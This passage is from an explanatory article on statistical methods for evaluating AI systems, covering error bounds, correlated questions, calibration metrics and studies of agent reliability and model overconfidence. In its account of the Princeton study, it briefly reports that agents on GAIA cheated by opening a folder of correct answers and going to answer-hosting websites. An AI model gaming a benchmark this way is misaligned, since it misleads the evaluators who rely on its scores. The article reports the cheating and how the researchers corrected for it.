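A mixed model gets its extra precision from assumptions, some of which are easier to check than others. Luettgau and colleagues recommend several routine checks. The evaluator runs the fitting procedure from several starting points and confirms that the results agree. Data simulated from the model should look plausible before fitting and resemble the real results afterwards. The evaluator can also compare how well different mixed models predict data they were not fitted to.

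These checks can reveal real problems. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found more scatter between runs than the basic coin-toss assumption implies, both on the competition problems of AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Adding one number to the model to allow for the extra scatter made it fit much better. The ranking of systems hardly changed, but the standard methods had greatly understated the uncertainty.

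Giving each system one ability number is another simplification, because it assumes that all systems find the same questions hard. Evaluators can relax this assumption by adding terms for particular combinations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which covers 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, adds separate terms for how well a model suits a benchmark and how well it suits the software around it. Both can change a ranking even when the models' average abilities stay the same.

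The link function is harder to check, and it matters most when errors are rare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted whole-benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve like the one above and with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Both predicted held-out scores about equally well. But on very easy questions the straight line gives an error rate of exactly zero, which the S-shaped curve never reaches. Data from the middle of the range may not show which is right, so an error rate of 0.1% obtained by extending the curve is much less trustworthy than one measured directly.

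### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (which has questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the methods gave similar accuracy figures but intervals of different widths.

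The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. Its intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy because they included uncertainty from sampling the questions, even though the questions were fixed. For generalized accuracy, they were valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrowed them, and using the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly claim to have the better model on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that it would be better on a new set of similar questions.

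Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks came close to the contrast between System A and System B. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether a model can tell if a logical argument is valid. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, while on the penguin task more of the variation lay between questions. Adding questions would therefore make the penguin score more precise, while extra runs would help more with the logic task.

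The estimated difficulties for GPQA-Diamond had little to do with the question writers' labels. The typical difficulty was almost the same for questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert. The undergraduate questions varied the most, and some were among the hardest or easiest of all. Subject mattered more, and chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a user can't safely assume that a system will make most of its mistakes on the questions that look hard to an expert.

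### Questions that go wrong together

The intervals so far are valid only if each question is drawn independently. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into several languages. A system that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in connection with tests of language models, gives the size of the loss. If the average group has *m* questions and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

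design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by this factor. Suppose the assistant's 200 questions came in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The design effect would be 3, and the effective sample size would be about 67. The Wilson interval would widen from 79.4%–89.3% to about 74.5%–91.6%.

Miller calculated the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio in the third:

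| Benchmark | Questions and groups | Correct standard error relative to the naive one | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 on 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 from 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 on 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Miller's method adds up how much the results within each group vary together, without assuming any particular pattern. A mixed model can also account for this correlation by including an extra term for each group. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows that the two methods agree when every pair of questions within a group has the same correlation, so a disagreement is a sign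 that the correlations differ. In an early version of his simulation, the fitting software estimated the group effect as zero even though he had built one into the data. An evaluator who relied on that output would have wrongly concluded that the questions were independent.

Neither method works well with few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors like Miller's, which tend to be too small when there are fewer. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

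### Showing that errors are very rare

Some uses need an error rate far below the assistant's 15%. A test that finds no errors puts only an upper limit on the rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of getting *n* independent answers all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free test. For small rates, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

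| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time thus takes about 300 trials without an error, or 473 if there is one error. A good system can easily fail the 300-trial test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it would get through 299 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. With a rate of 0.1%, it would still fail about a quarter of the time. To confirm a rate below 1%, a tester needs either a system that is much better than that or many more than 300 trials.

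The trials also have to be independent. Thirty questions with ten runs each are 300 trials, but for a system like System A they provide only 30 independent results, so the limit on its generalized error rate is about 10% rather than 1%. Groups of related questions cause a milder version of the same problem. Grading errors also matter more here. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of right answers, even a perfect system would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials with no errors recorded.

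Many specialised benchmarks are too small for this purpose. The 2025 AIME II has 15 problems, so a perfect score on one run is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%. A perfect score on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond would lower that limit to about 1.5%.

### The assumption of a random sample

These calculations of generalized accuracy assume that the tested questions are a random sample of the ones that matter. Miller states this assumption, describing the questions as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Real benchmarks are rarely random samples. Experts write questions they find interesting, and reviewers remove some of them. Nobody has a list of all the questions users will ask from which to draw a random sample. Some test questions may also have been in a system's training data, which makes them unrepresentative of new ones.

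The formulas don't account for how the questions were chosen. Wilson's interval for 170 right answers out of 200 is 79.4% to 89.3% whether the questions are a random sample of a user's own work or the first 200 in an old exam book. A longer test from the same book wouldn't fix this. If the assistant got 1,700 right out of 2,000, the interval would shrink to 83.4% to 86.5%, but a user who asked only hard questions could still expect about 70% of the answers to be right.

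## Calibration: comparing stated confidence with the rate of being right

A probability attached to each answer could help a user find the invented assistant's 30 wrong answers. This probability is the system's *stated confidence*, and it is *calibrated* if, for every value *p* that the system uses, a share *p* of the answers given with confidence *p* are right. In symbols,

P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

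If an AI system is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right, and 95% of those it gives with 95% confidence. A single wrong answer can't show that a confidence of 70% was a mistake, because three in ten such answers should be wrong. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and like the rate of correct conclusions, it applies to a stated set of tasks.

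### Ways to get a confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask it, after it finishes a task, how likely its answer is to be right. The reply is more generated text, so it shows what number the model produces when asked, which depends on the wording of the request. Models also tend to use only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that on a scale from 0 to 100, most ratings clustered on two or three values, such as 95 and 100.

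Another way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the fragments in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly those words. This works fairly well for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. With longer answers, the result depends on the wording as well as the content, because "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" are the same answer but have separate probabilities. A reasoning model's final answer can also look nearly certain because the trace has already stated it.

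A tester can instead run the question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 16 runs out of 20 give the same answer, the system's confidence in it is 80%. This measures how repeatable the answer is. The method would work well for System B from the previous section but not for System A, which would get a confidence of 100% for its repeated wrong answers. The tester also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy with numbers but hard with proofs.

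The last option is a separate predictor, a program trained on past answers marked right or wrong. It may use the text of the answer, the record of the steps taken, or the model's internal activity. Its confidence reflects how often similar answers were right in its training data, so it may become unreliable when the questions change. Some testers skip the training and ask another language model how likely the answer is to be right.

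In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured confidence by asking the agents how confident they were. They argue that this is the only method available to ordinary users of leading models, since developers don't expose the internal probabilities, trained predictors need labeled data, and judge models add cost and delay. That seems a little too strong, because anyone who can pay for extra runs can also check whether the answers agree.

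### A reliability table for the invented assistant

Suppose the invented assistant states a confidence of 95% on 140 of its 200 answers and 75% on the other 60. A *reliability table* compares these figures with the results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 126 | 90.0% | 83.9% to 93.9% |
| 75% | 60 | 44 | 73.3% | 61.0% to 82.9% |
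| All | 200 | 170 | 85.0% | 79.4% to 89.3% |

The assistant is overconfident in the answers it gives with 95% confidence. The interval for their accuracy doesn't reach 95%, so the gap is probably not just chance. The 75% answers are consistent with perfect calibration, though 60 answers are too few to rule out a gap of several points in either direction.

The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It is the average gap between stated confidence and share right, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

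ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − stated confidence|

For the assistant, this is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.0167 = 0.040, so its stated confidence is off by four percentage points on average.

The *Brier score* works on individual answers. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 75%, the figures are 0.0625 and 0.5625. The assistant's score is therefore

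(126 × 0.0025 + 14 × 0.9025 + 44 × 0.0625 + 16 × 0.5625) / 200 = 0.1235

This number is hard to interpret by itself, but it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.733)² | 0.0018 |
| Resolution | 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.85)² + 0.3 × (0.733 − 0.85)² | 0.0058 |
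| Base uncertainty | 0.85 × 0.15 | 0.1275 |

The calibration error is like ECE, but it squares the gaps. Resolution measures how far each group's rate of being right is from the overall rate of 85%. It lowers the score because confidence is informative when it separates answers that are right more often from those that are right less often. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall rate.

A system that also gets 170 of the 200 questions right but always states 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its resolution is also zero because all its answers fall into one confidence group, so its Brier score equals the base uncertainty, 0.1275. The assistant has worse calibration but a slightly better Brier score. It is also more useful, since a user who checks only its 60 less confident answers will find 16 of the 30 mistakes. The other system's stated confidence doesn't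 help the user choose which answers to check first.

### What a calibration figure can hide

The assistant uses only two levels of confidence, so its answers fall into two groups. A system that uses many levels may have only a few answers at each, so testers group similar levels into *bins*, such as 80% to 90%. They then compare the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) traces this binning method to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues.

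*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a system gives 82% confidence to 100 answers and gets 98 of them right, then gives 98% confidence to another 100 and gets 82 right. Its confidence is off by 16 points in both groups, and it is less accurate when it is more confident. But a bin from 80% to 100% has an average confidence of 90%, and 90% of the answers in it are right, so the measured calibration error is zero. The same can happen when a bin mixes hard questions, on which a system is overconfident, with easy ones, on which it is underconfident.

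Narrower bins avoid some of this cancelling but contain fewer answers, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 200 answers, all with confidences close to 80%, split into ten bins of 20. Each bin should have about 16 right answers, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual. Chance alone would give this system a measured ECE of around 0.07, which is worse than the assistant's. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves both effects for a version of the measure with squared gaps. Even with unlimited data, the binned error can't be larger than the true error and may be smaller. With limited data, the estimate of the binned error is biased, and the bias disappears only if the number of answers grows much faster than the number of bins.

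The choice of bins also affects the ECE. *Rescaling confidence* reports that changing from 10 bins to 20 altered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, by up to about 13% of its value. Because so many answers have a stated confidence of 90, 95 or 100, moving a boundary slightly can shift a large share of them into another bin. Bins of equal width also leave some nearly empty, so *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts the answers by confidence and puts equal numbers in each bin, with 11 bins for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as the share of correct answers rises from each bin to the next. None of these rules is clearly the correct one, so an ECE published without its bins is difficult to compare with another.

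A system that is nearly always right can also look well calibrated if it gives every answer the same high confidence, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. If it is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% confidence, its ECE is only 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong.

The Brier score needs no bins, but comparing it across tests is risky because it also depends on accuracy. A system that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence scores 0.25 on a test where it is right half the time and 0.09 on one where it is right 90% of the time, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either test. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA-3 answered exam questions in several languages. Its ECE was worst in Chinese, at 0.42, but its Brier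 score there, 0.196, was nearly the best among the non-English languages. The paper explains that the Brier score rewards low confidence when most answers are wrong, and advises against interpreting either measure when accuracy is no better than guessing.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is *proper* if a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose that probability is *q* and the system states *p*. The expected Brier score is

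*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the confidence the system states. The second is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward overstated confidence. If a tester penalized the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring it, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the system said 70%, but only 0.30 if it said 100%. Training a model on this rule would teach it to claim certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

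ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. The assistant could reduce its ECE from 0.040 to zero by replacing both of its confidence levels with 85%, but its Brier score would correctly get worse, because the change would remove the only information it gives about which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The *logarithmic score* is another proper rule. Its penalty is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is

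−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression as *p* changes is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The slope is negative when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal, and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the expected penalty is again lowest when *p* = *q*.

The two rules treat extreme confidence very differently:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
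|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a wrong answer at 99% confidence from one at 99.9%, even though 99.9% confidence implies a tenth as many errors. The logarithmic score is therefore better for uses that depend on very low error rates, but a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinite, and language models output 100% fairly often. On the invented test, the assistant scores better under both rules than the system that always outputs 85%. Its logarithmic score is 0.416, compared with 0.423 for that system.

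### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, a tester picks a confidence threshold, accepts every answer at or above it, and plots the share of right answers accepted on the vertical axis against the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis. Repeating this at lower and lower thresholds traces the curve from the bottom left corner, where no answers are accepted, to the top right, where all of them are.

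If the user accepts only answers that the assistant gives with at least 95% confidence, they accept 126 of the 170 right answers (74%) and 14 of the 30 wrong ones (47%). With a threshold of 75%, they accept every answer. When the share of right answers accepted is plotted against the share of wrong answers accepted, the area under the line through these points is 0.64.

The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The assistant's 170 right answers and 30 wrong answers form 170 × 30 = 5,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,016 of them, the wrong answer does in 616, and 2,468 are ties, so the AUROC is (2,016 + 1,234) / 5,100 = 0.64. It would be 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness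 or the assistant always said 85%.

How ties are scored matters when a system uses few confidence levels. The formula Rabanser and colleagues printed gives no credit for ties, which would reduce the assistant's score to 0.40 and give the system that always says 85% a score of zero. Their published scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, so their software probably counts ties in the normal way.

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. If the assistant said 60% and 10% instead of 95% and 75%, its AUROC would still be 0.64, although its calibration would be very poor. Confidences with good discrimination but bad calibration are still useful for deciding which answers to check first, but much less useful for deciding whether the most confident answers are reliable enough to act on without checking.

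*Selective accuracy* is closer to that decision. The tester lets the system answer only when it is most confident, and measures how often those answers are right. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a curve that shows what a user gains by letting the system decline:

| Share answered | Error rate of the assistant | Always 85% | Perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
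| 70% | 10.0% | 15% | 0% |
| 85% | 12.9% | 15% | 0% |
| 100% | 15.0% | 15% | 15% |

The middle row assumes that the assistant answers a random half of its 75% group. A user who needs an error rate below 10% can't get it by setting a confidence threshold, because the assistant is wrong 10% of the time even in its most confident group. Readers can't tell this from the AUROC of 0.64.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

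In a February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues used calibration, discrimination and the Brier score as part of a wider study of whether agents are reliable. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent has to change or cancel airline bookings while following the company's rules. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

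Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data such as dates and field names. At the end of a task, a prompt asked the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100. The whole study took about 500 benchmark runs and produced twelve metrics, all scaled so that 1 is best:

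| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether they take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal accuracy |
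| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks where it broke one |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

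Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small gains on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well but often did worse when instructions were reworded. They also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

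Calibration improved clearly in the newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. Newer models became better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at predicting which GAIA tasks they would fail. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failures are easier to anticipate on τ-bench because the possible actions are limited and the simulated customer's replies may give clues. However, the improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. In the selective accuracy curves, most models did no better than chance on τ-bench, while most did modestly better than chance on GAIA. Small differences between models on τ-bench mean little because it had only 26 tasks.

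A system with accurate confidence will also look overconfident if the answer key marks some of its right answers wrong. Calibration was among the measures that improved most when the researchers used only the 26 sound τ-bench tasks instead of the full set of 50. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that errors in answer keys can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy.

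### Later versions and criticism

The final version of the study covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The newest came out in May 2026, so the study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other later models. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the new models were much more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker's leaderboard, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of 0.54, the same as an agent with 27.9% accuracy.

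The final version also corrects a mistake in outcome consistency. The preprint's formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs weren't unanimous, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The new formula is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded, so four successes now score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five runs are still few for this purpose. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score zero but would average 0.2, because some of its results will be uneven by chance.

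The researchers also corrected for cheating. Agents on GAIA had access to a folder containing the correct answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers report that the main trend still holds after they blocked these ways of cheating.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the first study, found worse problems with stated confidence on a different benchmark. It tested five agents, based on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%, which means an ECE of at least 0.61. They stated lower confidence when their tools returned more errors, though the number of errors was unrelated to whether they succeeded.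 No agent's stated confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. This last result is imprecise because there were only about 14 failures per agent on average, but the underconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

The way the researchers asked for confidence may partly explain results like this. The prompt in the first study tells an agent to consider whether it ran into errors, which could encourage it to lower its confidence because of errors it has already fixed. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, makes the general point that a prompt's wording can manipulate self-reported confidence. The review also questions the use of a language model to judge how harmful failures are, and whether some of the twelve metrics measure nearly the same thing.

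In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list three ways their conclusions could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Finally, reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, though they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

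Another weakness of the overall score is that its predictability part depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which includes base uncertainty. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% gets about 0.95, while one that is right half the time and always says 50% gets 0.75, even though neither agent's confidence helps predict which tasks it will fail. The tracker's most accurate agent has a predictability of 0.81, but it would have scored about 0.84 if it had stated its average accuracy of 80% on every task. Some of the measured progress in predictability may therefore be progress in accuracy, which would strengthen the study's main finding of a gap between the two.

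The PREreview reviewer also objects to weighting the metrics equally, since different failures matter for a bank than for a research assistant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the study's measures but reports them separately, and recommends that testers set a minimum acceptable result before testing.

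## How well calibrated reasoning models are

Language models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, at least on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). They registered their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to pick favourable results. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. But calibration varied widely between question sets, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

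### The hard-easy effect

The models did very well on school science questions and SAT reading passages but were underconfident on both. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, they were right only 58.6% of the time and were clearly overconfident. The LSAT result covers just 86 of 230 questions because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable format.

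Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set in which only difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

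Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and have known it in people since the 1970s. Part of it can arise without any bias, simply because confidence is a noisy guide to difficulty. Suppose half of a system's questions are easy (it gets 95% right) and half are hard (it gets 55% right), and it can tell which is which only three times out of four. Among questions that look easy, 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85% of its answers are right. Among those that look hard, 65% are. If it states exactly these figures, it is perfectly calibrated:

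| Questions | States 85% | States 65% | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% of the time | 25% of the time | 80% | 95% |
| Hard | 25% of the time | 75% of the time | 70% | 55% |
| All | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 75% | 75% |

The system is nevertheless 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. Testers who used only easy questions would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who used only hard ones.

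Noise of this kind doesn't explain everything Michael and colleagues found. In LifeEval, the difficulty is printed in the question, so a model doesn't have to guess it, but some models' confidence still barely changed with difficulty. If a model stated the same confidence for every question, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for each point of added difficulty. For Claude Haiku 3, it rose by 0.996 points. The average rise was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models also had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, although the two groups guessed ages almost equally well. This comparison somewhat favours the reasoning models, because the chat group included older and smaller models such as an 8-billion-weight Llama.

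Newer models have the same problem, but less uniformly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models got worse Brier scores than random guessing with matching confidence. Overconfidence can cause this even when a model is usually right. With four options, a guesser that always states 25% confidence scores 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.30 (lower is better). Two models beat the human tester, though one person is a weak basis for comparison.

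### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The largest published calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, uses root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the tested models had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, according to an older copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model had reached 25.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 50%. In autumn 2026, the top model had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%, and the second had 46.5% and 20%.

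Much of the apparent progress in calibration would have happened even if the models' stated confidence had not changed, because their accuracy rose. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have a calibration error of about 91 points if it got 3% of the questions right, and 39 points if it got 55% right.

A little arithmetic helps to separate the two. The root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives a ceiling on how confident the model was on average. The table applies this to the two leading rows and to some of the models that the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists by name as of May 2026:

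| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second most accurate, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The top model may have been about as confident as the much weaker models of 2025. The second model must have been more cautious, since its average confidence was at most about 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy and a calibration error of 51, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration at this level.

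How the organisers chose questions also makes every model look worse. They considered a question only if several leading models of the time answered it incorrectly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. This rule favours questions that models get wrong, including those they get wrong confidently. Errors in the answer key have the same effect. An earlier version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research group FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partially replicated this finding and has since released revised versions. A model with a calibration error of 39 on this exam could therefore be much better calibrated on ordinary questions.

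### Whether longer reasoning helps

The LifeEval results suggest that reasoning models are better calibrated, but the models tested differ in many other ways. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more closely matched models. They paired each of six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion weights, with an ordinary model built on the same underlying network. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder exam questions, and chose one of ten ranges to express its confidence. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination.

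Higher accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration. On the trivia set TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 73% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 72%, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. The ordinary model had put more than 80% of its answers in the two confidence ranges around 85% and 95%. On the other trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its counterpart but still better calibrated. All the reasoning models were nevertheless poorly calibrated on that second set, with ECEs of about 0.2 or more.

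Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause by stopping the trace at various points and making the model immediately give its answer and confidence. In one example, the answer was the same at every point, but confidence rose when the model confirmed a fact, fell when it considered another answer, and rose again when it rejected that answer. Calibration improved steadily over the trace in reasoning models but not in ordinary ones. When the researchers removed the detours and second thoughts from the traces, calibration got much worse. Ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of reasoning with such detours and second thoughts.

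The count of 33 includes results that appear to contain a copying error. The published figures for the reasoning model QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical to the last digit on all six sets. Correct figures for Qwen3 would provide the cleanest test, because they would compare a single model with its reasoning switched on and off. The other models still show a consistent advantage.

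Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that more reasoning can cause overconfidence. They propose that a model commits to an answer in its first few words and that each later step tends to support it. Confidence would then rise with the length of the trace even when the answer was wrong. This argument is plausible if the model never reconsiders, but Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models do reconsider.

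Their experiment doesn't support the claim very well either. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions with four limits on the length of the trace. Only 574 of 1,368 requests across the study gave a valid response. The ECE fell from 0.104 with the lightest reasoning to 0.015 with the heaviest, so calibration improved. But they also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every limit, and the ECE can't be smaller than that gap. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two come from different sets of answers.

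### Reinforcement learning on right answers

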